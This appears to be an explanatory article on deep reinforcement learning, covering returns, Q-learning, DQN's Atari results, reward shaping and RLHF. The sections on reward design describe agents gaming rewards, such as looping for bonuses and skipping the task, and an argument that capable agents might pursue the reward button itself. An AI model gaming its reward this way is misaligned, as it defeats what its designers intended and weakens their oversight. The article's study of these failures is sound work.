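# How deep reinforcement learning works and how its agents discover strategies

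## What deep reinforcement learning is

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take. The program acts, a rule that people wrote turns the result into a number, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that actions followed by high numbers become more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning, is decades old. "Deep" refers to deep neural networks, which are adjustable mathematical functions with many layers, also used in image recognition and chatbots. Researchers have used the combination to train programs that play Go and video games, control robots and steer high-altitude balloons. Much of the evidence comes from games, because a game has a score and a computer can replay it as many times as the budget allows.

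### One pass of the loop

Breakout is a game for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of coloured bricks at the top. Each brick the ball hits disappears and adds to the score. Farama Foundation's *Breakout*, which documents a version of the game widely used for training, lists four actions: do nothing, fire (which serves the ball), move right and move left. The agent is the system that observes, chooses among these actions and undergoes training. The environment is everything the agent acts on. Here, it consists of a program that imitates the console and the code that reads the score.

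Suppose the ball in Breakout is falling towards the lower right and the paddle is too far left. The agent receives an observation, which is the current screen, a grid of 210 by 160 coloured dots. It chooses "right". The environment moves the game forward a fraction of a second, so the paddle shifts and the ball drops a little. It then returns the next screen and a reward. The reward is a number, here the change in the score, which is 0 because no brick broke. The cycle repeats until the game ends, when the player has lost five balls. One complete run is called an episode. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same cycle for present-day systems.

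A single frame of Breakout does not show which way the ball is moving. The standard theory assumes that the present situation contains everything that affects what happens next (the Markov property), so one frame is not enough. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at the company DeepMind (2013) gave their agent the last four frames stacked together. They also let it choose an action only on every fourth frame and repeated that action in between, which at 60 frames a second comes to about 15 decisions a second.

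### Return, value and Q-value

The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the scene above, a policy might give "right" a probability of 0.8 and "left" 0.2. Training changes the policy, and judging whether a change is an improvement requires a measure that includes rewards beyond the next one.

That measure is the return, the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the episode ends at step $T$, the return from step $t$ is

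$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

Here $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

The rules that Atari publishes for Breakout give 7 points for a red or orange brick, 4 for a yellow or green one and 1 for a blue or aqua one. Shrink an episode to three steps: the agent moves the paddle (reward 0), the ball breaks a blue brick (1), the ball breaks a red brick (7). With a discount factor of 0.9 the return from the first step is

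$$R_1 = 0 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.81 \times 7 = 6.57$$

The return from the second step is 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3, and the return from the third is 7. Each return equals that step's reward plus 0.9 times the return from the next step. For the first step, this again gives 0 + 0.9 × 7.3 = 6.57. Many learning rules are based on this relation.

One reason to discount rewards is to keep their sum finite in tasks with no natural end. *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026), a beginner's tutorial, gives the example of a controller that runs indefinitely, for which a plain sum could grow without limit. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to only 10. The factor also determines how much later rewards count in training. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 percent of its size, but one 1,000 steps away, a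 little over a minute of Breakout at 15 decisions a second, counts for less than 0.01 percent. The usual factor for chess and Go is 1, since a win is worth the same whenever it comes.

The same situation does not always lead to the same return. The policy may pick a different action next time, and the environment may be partly random. The current version of the Breakout software, for example, ignores the agent's new action a quarter of the time and repeats the previous one. The value of a situation is therefore defined as the expected, or average, return from it under a given policy. The Q-value is the expected return after taking a given action in that situation and following the policy from then on.

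Suppose the agent's previous action was "left", and that catching the ball leads to a return of 6 and missing it to a return of 0. If the agent now chooses "right", the paddle moves right with probability 0.75, so the Q-value of "right" is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. The Q-value of "left" is 0. A policy that picks "right" with probability 0.8 gives the situation a value of 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6. The immediate reward for moving right is always 0, but the Q-value of "right" is positive because it includes the rewards that may follow.

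Mnih and colleagues plotted such an estimate during a stretch of Seaquest, a submarine game. The predicted value jumped when an enemy appeared at the edge of the screen, before the agent scored. It peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit and fell back once the enemy was gone.

### Why a table is not enough

An agent with the correct Q-values for the best possible play could just take the action with the highest one. These values aren't known in advance, so the agent has to estimate them during training and store the estimates. The obvious way to store them is in a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action, which works well for noughts and crosses.

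The table would be too big for Breakout. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, gives the number of possible images as the number of shades raised to the power of the number of pixels. An Atari screen has 33,600 pixels and 128 colours, and 128 to the power 33,600 has about 70,800 digits. Nearly all of those images are coloured noise that Breakout never shows, so a fairer count includes only the patterns of bricks in the wall. The maximum score of 864 for clearing two walls implies 108 bricks in each, if all six colours have equally many. Each brick is either standing or gone, so there are up to 2 to the power 108 patterns, or about 3 followed by 32 zeros, without counting the positions of the ball and the paddle. The 2013 agent trained on ten million frames, so it would have left almost the whole table blank.

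Besides the table's size, another problem is that each row is separate, so a correct entry for one screen doesn't help with a screen that differs by a single brick. Mnih and colleagues call the method "totally impractical" because it estimates every situation separately, "without any generalisation".

A neural network replaces the table with a function. Its input here is the brightness of each pixel. The first layer multiplies these numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, sets negative sums to zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer of the 2013 network has one output per action, the estimated Q-value of that action. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, the Breakout version has roughly 680,000 weights, and it uses the same weights for every screen the game can produce.

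The network can respond to screens the agent has never seen because it uses the same weights for every screen, so what it learns from one carries over to others. Its early layers are convolutional. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that such layers apply learned filters that pick out local patterns. The same small filter passes over the whole picture, so weights that respond to a ball on the left also respond to a ball on the right.

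Because all screens share the network's weights, an adjustment that improves the output for one screen also shifts the output for screens where it was already fine. Earlier researchers had found that Q-value estimates could diverge when a neural network produced them, and for years most of the field used simpler functions with stronger guarantees of convergence. Researchers knew that problems of this size required replacing the table with a network well before anyone could make that work reliably on raw images.

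Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce a measure of error, usually the squared difference between the network's output and a target. The gradient gives how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, and the method moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. For example, a network might have a single weight of 0.5, which multiplies its input. For an input of 2, it outputs 1. If the target is 3, the squared error is 4 and the gradient is −8, so raising the weight lowers the error. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.4, to 0.9. The output becomes 1.8 and the squared error falls to 1.44. Training repeats this many times for all the weights at once, using small random batches of examples (32 at a time in the 2013 work).

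### Learning from a score instead of an answer

That procedure depends on the target. In supervised learning, the most familiar kind of machine learning, people provide the target. For example, a training set for telling dogs from cats consists of pictures that people have labeled "dog" or "cat", and the error measures how far the network's answer is from the label.

A reinforcement learning agent receives a reward for what it did but isn't told what it should have done. If the agent moves left and misses the ball, the score doesn't change, so the reward is 0. The agent can't tell from that 0 that moving right would have saved the ball, or even that its last move was the mistake. It can find out only by trying something else in a similar situation and comparing what follows.

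An agent's training examples also depend on its own behaviour. A set of labelled pictures stays the same however badly the network does on it, but an agent that keeps to the left side of the screen gathers experience almost entirely from that side. Plaat reasonably sees an advantage in learning without a teacher, because a supervised learner can get no further than its examples allow, while an agent that learns from reward doesn't have this limit. But the reward after an action is a single number, which contains much less information than a correct answer would and often comes late.

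In Breakout, the delay between an action and its reward is short. The ball breaks a brick and scores a point perhaps a second after leaving the paddle, and in that second the agent makes a dozen more choices that have no effect on the hit. In Go, the reward is usually +1, 0 or −1, given at the end of the game. The credit assignment problem is the difficulty of deciding which earlier actions led to a delayed reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces it to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1961 remark that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions".

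The survey separates the question of which actions deserve credit or blame from the question of which weights inside the network do. Gradient descent determines how to adjust the weights once there is a target, but it doesn't identify which actions were useful. Discounting relies on a rough guess that rewards soon after an action have more to do with it than later rewards, which is wrong whenever an early move decides a game. Repetition helps more, because over thousands of episodes the actions that matter are associated with higher returns, while irrelevant ones show no consistent link to them.

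### What "starting from random" means

Accounts of these systems often report that an agent learned a game "from scratch". In the narrow sense this means that the weights begin as random numbers. The first Q-values are therefore noise, and a policy that followed them would behave arbitrarily. The 2013 agent did not follow them at first: all its actions were random at the outset, and the share of random ones fell to a tenth over the first million frames. Random play scores 1.2 points on average in Breakout, where an expert human scored 31. Those occasional lucky points are all that training has to begin with. Even they are not guaranteed, since a policy that always chose "do nothing" would never serve the ball and would sit in front of an idle game for ever. (Many recent agents start from a pretrained model, a network already trained on human data.)

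*From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) introduced the DeepMind agent, which by then played 49 Atari games, and said that it received only the screen pixels, the available actions and the score. Those were its only inputs, but people had also supplied the environment, the set of actions, the reward and the learning rule, and had made many smaller decisions. For the 2013 version, researchers cropped the screen and turned it grey. They also found that having the agent act on every fourth frame made the lasers in Space Invaders invisible, because of the rate at which the lasers blink, so they changed the interval to three for that game.

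Scores differ widely in scale between Atari games, so Mnih and colleagues also changed the reward during training, turning every positive reward into 1 and every negative one into −1. This let them use the same training settings for all seven games in the study. In the three-step episode above, the blue brick and the red brick would then earn the same reward, and the return would fall from 6.57 to 1.71. An agent trained on that reward can't learn that a red brick is worth seven blue ones, even though it sees the whole screen apart from the colours.

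## Writing the reward

Turning every positive reward into 1 changed what the agent could learn from Breakout without changing the game's rules. Changing a single number in the reward can also produce a different kind of play. In *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) trained two agents of the kind DeepMind built for Atari games to play Pong together. Each player in Pong moves a paddle to stop a ball from getting past. An agent always received −1 for letting the ball through. When the player who scored received +1, the agents learned to serve quickly and often bounced the ball off the walls. Agents trained in a version where the scorer also received −1 learned to pass the ball straight across the screen, which produced the long rallies the researchers wanted. But these agents also put off serving for a long time, because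 with no positive rewards available, playing could only lower their total reward.

### Wins, scores and progress

The simplest choice is to reward only winning. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, trained on the result of each game alone. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with earlier research on Go, which treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives. A reward for winning doesn't include anyone's opinion about how to play, so it can't penalise a good move that experts dislike.

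Such a reward is sparse, meaning it is zero at almost every step. An agent that always loses gets the same return whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. AlphaZero avoided this problem by playing against itself, so one side won nearly every game. A dense reward gives information at many steps. A video game's own score is often fairly dense, and researchers don't have to write it because the game's makers already have. But the makers wrote it to entertain people, and it may give points for things other than finishing the game.

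When wins and scores are too rare, designers add shaping rewards for intermediate progress. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to put away a mug and earns a reward for each action that brings the mug closer to the sink. Shaping can let an agent learn a task it otherwise couldn't. But it also builds the designer's guess about how to do the task into the reward, and the agent may find a way to collect the shaping rewards without doing the task.

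### When circling beats finishing

Suppose an agent can finish a short course on its third step for a reward of 10. It can also loop past a bonus worth 1, which it collects on the first step, and be back at the start after the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, finishing directly is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Circling for ever brings the bonus on every other step, which is worth

$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.3$$

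Going round once and then finishing is worth 1 + 0.81 × 8.1, or about 7.6, so finishing directly, worth 8.1, is best. If the designer raises the bonus to 2, circling forever is worth about 10.5 and the agent should never finish. Circling becomes the better choice once the bonus exceeds about 1.54. An agent that circles under the larger bonus has learned correctly, since circling is the optimal policy for the reward it was given. An agent in a boat-racing game similarly went in circles collecting bonus targets instead of finishing the race.

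The bonus is only one of the numbers that decide the matter:

| Setting | Finishing | Circling | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.9, bonus 1 | 8.1 | 5.3 | Finishing |
| Discount factor 0.9, bonus 2 | 8.1 | 10.5 | Circling |
| Discount factor 0.95, bonus 1 | 9.0 | 10.3 | Circling |
| Discount factor 0.9, bonus 1, rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 | 0.81 | 5.3 | Circling |

The discount factor is part of the definition of the task, though people often treat it as a technical setting. Here, if a designer raises it to 0.95 to make the agent give later rewards more weight, the agent never finishes, because an endless stream of small rewards now adds up to more than the prize for finishing. The agent also never finishes if the factor is below about 0.34, because the prize on the third step is then discounted so heavily that the bonus on the first step outweighs it.

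Clipping reverses the answer because it cuts the prize from 10 to 1 and leaves the bonus unchanged. Without clipping, however, a step size that suits a game scored in single points can change the weights far too much in a game scored in hundreds, because the gradient of a squared error grows with the error. Dividing all rewards by the same number would preserve the ranking of policies, but the designer would need a suitable number for each game. Clipping avoids this, and it seems to do little harm in many Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used clipping for Atari but rejected it for simulated robots, where the relative size of the rewards affects what the agent learns.

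### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

The circling problem turned up early in work on shaping. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) show the same mistake on a line of positions, where every step gives a reward of −1 and a step in the right direction adds 3. A step forward and a step back together give a net reward of 1, and the agent can repeat this indefinitely.

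Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the situation is. When the agent moves from $s$ to a new situation $s'$, the extra reward is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor of the task. Ng and his co-authors proved that adding this term never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, so a designer who wants to use one safely has to know something more about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless too.)

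On the course above, let the potential be 0 at the start, 3 after one step, 6 after two and 0 at the finish. The first step now earns 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 and the second earns 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4. The third earns the prize of 10 minus 6, which is 4. The return is 2.7 + 0.9 × 2.4 + 0.81 × 4 = 8.1, the same as before, but the agent now gets a positive reward on its first step in the right direction.

The total stays the same because each potential enters the sum twice. On arriving somewhere the agent gains $\gamma$ times the potential of that place, and on leaving it loses the potential itself, one step later and so multiplied by $\gamma$. The two amounts cancel. Over a run of $T$ steps only the ends are left:

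$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The bonus of 2 takes this form if the start has potential 0 and the bonus point has potential 2.22. Arriving at the bonus point then gives a reward of 0.9 × 2.22 = 2. Going back to the start gives −2.22, which counts as −2 after one step's discount. The two rewards cancel, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the loop, and finishing is best again. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps in a loop can still bring a positive reward.

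In a task that never ends, the term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded, and every policy's return changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$. In a task that ends, the designer must set the potential of every final situation to zero. Otherwise the agent earns something for ending the episode in one place and not another. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also apply this condition to episodes that the training code cuts off after a fixed number of steps. They warn that adding the same constant to every reward can change the optimal policy for the same reason. Adding 2 to every reward on the course makes finishing worth about 13.5, while wandering forever without touching the bonus is worth 20.

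The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, but not that training will find them sooner. Shaping also preserves the faults of the original reward, so if circling was optimal before, it still is afterwards. Ng and his co-authors suggested choosing a potential close to the value of each situation under the best policy. They tested this on a grid where a move went in the intended direction 80 percent of the time and at random otherwise. The potential was minus a rough estimate of the steps remaining, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

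Even a perfect potential can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko used the exact optimal values as potentials on a 25-by-25 grid, so that each best action earned a shaped reward of 0 and every other action earned less. An agent whose Q-values all began at 0 converged fast, but agents that began at −1 or at 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. The agent that began at −1 kept repeating poor actions, because whatever it happened to try first looked better than what it hadn't tried. The one that began at 1 had to try everything, possibly several times. Wiewiora had already proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, for agents that keep their Q-values in a table, that shaping of this kind has the same effect on learning as adding the potentials to the initial Q-values. The theory is a weaker guide with neural networks, and Müller and Kudenko found that adding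 a constant to the potential could noticeably improve learning, even though it should make no difference to the best policy.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

Some tasks have no score, and nobody knows how to write one. Christiano and colleagues wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which a person can recognise without being able to define a good one using joint angles. They had people compare short video clips of the agent's behaviour, then used those comparisons to train a second neural network to predict the reward.

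Three processes ran side by side. The agent acted and trained on the predicted reward. The software picked pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and a person marked which was better, or that they were equally good, or that they couldn't be compared. The reward network then trained on all the answers so far. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips, the model gives the probability that the person prefers the first clip as

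$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}}$$

With sums of 2 and 1, that probability is 0.73. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, so gradient descent changes the network more when its prediction was wrong. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two. Only the difference between the sums matters, so comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine the zero point of the reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, because people still make mistakes when one clip is plainly better.

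The method needed little human work. People answered in three to five seconds on average and saw less than 1 percent of the agent's experience. About 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward in the simulated robot tasks, and the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, or roughly five hours, and the results were more mixed. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the game's own score with a comparable learning rule. An agent playing at random rarely overtakes another car, and the people comparing clips tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, which amounted to shaping.

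The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected them only at the beginning, the reward network captured only part of the true reward, and some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), first trained the agent to imitate recordings of expert play and then used comparisons to improve it, since imitation alone can't take an agent much beyond the people it copies.

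Developers now use this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), mainly on language models, where people compare two written answers instead of two clips. Bahrpeyma classes RLHF as replacing the reward, because there is no original task reward to add the learned one to. The theorem on potentials therefore doesn't apply, and a mistake in the learned reward changes the task itself. The model also usually receives only one score, at the end of an answer, so the reward is sparse again, though some methods spread it over the individual words. Dharna and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as the stage in which developers teach pretrained models skills such as mathematics and coding. A program can often check the results of these tasks, so the reward doesn't have to depend on human preferences.

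### What reward does to an agent

Researchers disagree about how much a reward can produce, and about what training on it leaves in the network. Silver and colleagues take the most ambitious position on the first question. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of ...". A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to recognise utensils, remember where things are and perhaps persuade children to make less mess. These abilities would come from the difficulty of the environment, and many different rewards would produce much the same ones. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that an agent able to learn well by trial and error in a rich enough environment would develop general intelligence. Their main example is AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames from a reward based only on the game's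 result.

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues object to combining all of an agent's objectives into one number. Silver and colleagues had noted that one number can represent a weighted combination of several objectives. But a weighted sum fixes the trade-off between objectives in advance, so enough speed can make up for any loss of safety. Vamplew and colleagues prefer agents that keep the objectives separate. They also think that building general intelligence on a single reward would be unacceptably dangerous even if it worked. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) accepts the objection but concedes that rewards with several components are hard to design.

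Ordinary rewards also can't express some goals, a result that *Reward is not enough* (2022) cites against the hypothesis. Suppose an agent passes two junctions and should turn the same way at both, with left and right equally acceptable. If the reward for a turn depends only on the junction and the direction, the returns of left-left and right-right add up to the same total as those of left-right and right-left, so the good policies can't both have higher returns than both bad ones. Including the earlier turn in the agent's observation solves the problem, so this is more an argument against careless definitions of the situation than against reward itself.

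Herbert Roitblat's objection, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), is harder to answer. He called the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless", because its supporters cite solutions that are consistent with it and no evidence that could have contradicted it. He seems right about the hypothesis in its broadest form, since almost any behaviour maximises some reward. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this when they say they mean to claim something stronger. The conjecture about learning is easier to test, but success at Go is limited evidence for it because Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner.

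Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, addressed the second question in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward is used to calculate changes to the network's weights, which strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, but that the trained network need not represent or pursue reward. In his view, the common description of an agent as trying to maximise its reward confuses the training procedure with its product. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the routines for spotting rubbish and picking it up. The robot might later learn that the button exists and still have no reason to seize it, because training never strengthened any computation aimed at the button.

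One reply is that some agents do calculate expected reward when they act, for example by picking the action with the highest Q-value, which is an estimate of future reward, or by planning ahead with predicted rewards. Turner's argument fits best where the network outputs action probabilities directly. But Q-values are learned from past experience, so an agent that has never pressed the button may not accurately estimate the reward that would follow.

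Another reply concerns capable agents that understand how their training works. An agent that pursues the button press itself will earn more than one that pursues rubbish collection, because the second loses some reward whenever the person pressing the button makes a mistake. If both kinds arise during training, training should favour the first. How often that kind arises is an empirical question. An agent that exploits its score doesn't settle it, because the circling agent on the course would behave the same way whether it was after the bonus itself or reward in general.

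The two positions are largely compatible. Silver and colleagues ask what behaviour the highest return would require, while Turner asks what a particular course of training puts into a network. The behaviour a network has learned can differ from the behaviour that would earn the highest return in situations that training did not cover, such as a new level in which an agent heads for the spot where the prize used to be.

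## Turning reward into better actions

A reward scores what the agent did, and a learning rule turns those scores into changes to the network's weights. Researchers use two families of rule. In value learning, the network estimates the Q-value of each action and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, so its play improves as the estimates become more accurate. In policy learning, the network outputs the probability of each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Value learning suits tasks with a short list of actions where experience is hard to collect, because it can use the same experience many times. Policy learning suits continuous actions, such as how hard to push a robot's joint, and tasks where a fast simulator can supply plenty of fresh experience. Many current methods combine the two.

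### Q-learning in a corridor

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning, the best-known rule for learning values, in his 1989 doctoral thesis. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in situation $s'$. The rule then changes the estimate for that one action:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The target is $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward the agent just received plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the new situation. If the episode has ended, the target is the reward alone. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate moves halfway to the target. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping.

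Take a corridor of three cells with a goal at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right. Stepping from cell 3 into the goal ends the episode with a reward of 1, and every other reward is 0. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5 and all Q-values start at 0. The agent wanders until it happens to step into the goal. Until then every target was 0, so no estimate changed. Now the Q-value of "right" in cell 3 rises halfway to 1. If the agent then walks straight from cell 1 to the goal each time, the Q-values of "right" develop like this:

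| After | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First success | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One more walk | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| Two more walks | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Nine more walks | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| In the limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first of these further walks, the step out of cell 2 leads to a cell whose best Q-value is 0.5. The target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and cell 2's estimate moves halfway there, from 0 to 0.225. Cell 1's estimate stays at 0 because cell 2's was still 0 when the agent left cell 1. The reward first affects cell 1's estimate on the next walk.

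So the reward spreads backwards by one cell per walk. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, the estimate for the first cell wouldn't change until the thousandth success. The agent could instead wait for the end of the episode and move every estimate towards the actual return, which would give 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5 after one straight walk. This is faster here, but the return also includes the effects of every accident and bad move that followed, so it varies more from one episode to the next.

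The maximum in the target makes Q-learning off-policy, meaning that it learns about one policy while the agent follows another. If the agent steps left from cell 2 by accident, the update still uses the value of playing perfectly from cell 1 onwards. The Q-value of "left" in cell 2 therefore approaches 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and the accident doesn't lower the Q-value of "right". This lets the agent experiment while it learns. Agents commonly do so with an ε-greedy policy, which takes a random action with probability ε (epsilon) and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. With a table, Q-learning converges to the correct values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

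### The deep Q-network

Mnih and colleagues named the network they used in place of a table a deep Q-network, or DQN. It takes in the last four screens, which the software shrinks to 84 by 84 grey dots. Gradient descent reduces the squared difference between the network's estimate and the Q-learning target:

$$L(\theta) = \Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\Big)^2$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of weights being trained, and $\theta^-$ is the set used to compute the target. Suppose breaking a brick earns a reward of 1 and the best Q-value on the next screen is 5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 5 = 5.95$. If the estimate was 5.5, the squared error is about 0.2 and the update raises the estimate. The calculation treats the target as a fixed number, although it also depends on a network's output.

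DQN stores each step (situation, action, reward, next situation) in a replay memory that holds the latest million, and trains its network on random batches of 32 rather than on each step as it happens. Consecutive screens are nearly identical, so a batch of consecutive steps would contain little more information than a single step. Random batches also mix the experience of many past versions of the policy. Without this mixing, the training data would change abruptly whenever the best-looking action switched from left to right, and Mnih and colleagues feared that the resulting feedback could trap the weights in a poor state or make them diverge. Kumaran and Hassabis reported that performance deteriorated severely when the team turned replay off.

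Replay also lets the agent learn more from each step. In the corridor, replaying the stored step from cell 2 to cell 3 after the first success would raise cell 2's value to 0.225 without another walk.

DeepMind's larger version of 2015 added a target network. Neighbouring screens look alike, so an update that raises the Q-value on one screen often raises it on the next screen too, and with it the target. The estimate then chases a target that keeps moving away. The 2015 version calculated targets with a separate copy of the network and refreshed the copy only now and then. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists the settings of this version, because its experiments reused them:

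| Setting | 2013 version | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 7 | 49 |
| Weights in the Breakout network | about 680,000 | about 1.7 million |
| Training per game | 10 million frames | 200 million frames |
| Share of random actions | from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames | from 1 to 0.1 over the first million steps |
| Target network | none | a copy, refreshed every 10,000 steps |

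The agent in the 2015 version made 50 million decisions during training, one for every four frames. The games therefore ran for 200 million frames, or more than 38 days at normal speed, though accounts often give the total as 50 million frames. The network trained on one batch after every fourth decision, so each stored step entered about eight batches before the software overwrote it.

### Scores on 49 games

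The 2013 agent beat an expert human player at Breakout, Pong and Enduro. It scored 1,705 in Seaquest, where the expert scored 28,010, and Mnih and colleagues put such failures down to games that need a strategy over long stretches of time. For the 2015 version, DeepMind trained a separate network for each of 49 games, with the same design and settings throughout. Kumaran and Hassabis reported that it outperformed earlier machine learning methods in 43 of them. A selection shows how uneven the results were:

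| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | DQN as a share of human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,708% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 20,182 | 5,286 | 26% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Asteroids | 719 | 13,157 | 1,629 | 7% |
| Gravitar | 173 | 2,672 | 307 | 5% |
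| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 3% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

In the last column, 0 percent is the score from random play and 100 percent is the score of a professional games tester. DQN's median was 93.5 percent. Its mean was 241 percent, but a few very high scores account for much of that. It beat the tester in 23 games, including Breakout, where it learned to tunnel through the wall. It scored below 20 percent in eight games.

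These failures probably have different causes. In Montezuma's Revenge, random play almost never reaches a reward, so the agent had little to learn from. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player constantly earns points by eating dots, so rare rewards can't explain the failure. Clipping may be part of the reason, since it makes a ghost worth hundreds of points count the same as a dot worth ten.

The scores also depended on where the games began. In a second test, evaluators started the agents from 100 positions taken from a human expert's play and let them go on for up to 30 minutes instead of five. DQN's median fell to 47.5 percent.

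### How value estimates run away

Mnih and colleagues had no proof that their method would converge, and there are good reasons to worry that it might not. A network with a single weight $w$ is enough to show the problem. It estimates the value of situation A as $w$ and that of situation B as $2w$. A leads to B, B ends the episode, and all rewards are 0, so both values should be 0.

Suppose $w$ starts at 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The target for A is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the estimate is 1, so gradient descent raises $w$. That also raises the estimate for B, and therefore the next target for A. With a step size of 0.05, every update at A multiplies $w$ by 1.08. After 100 updates, $w$ is about 2,200.

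The estimate runs away only because of three conditions in combination:

- A and B share a weight, as situations do under any function approximation. In a table, the entry for B would stay at 2 and the entry for A would stop at 1.8.
- The target for A comes from the estimate for B, which is bootstrapping. With the actual return of 0 as the target, $w$ would shrink towards 0.
- Training updates A and never B, which can happen when the data come from a different policy. An agent learning on-policy, from the policy it is following, would go on from A to B and update there too. That update cuts $w$ by 40 percent, which more than cancels the 8 percent rise.

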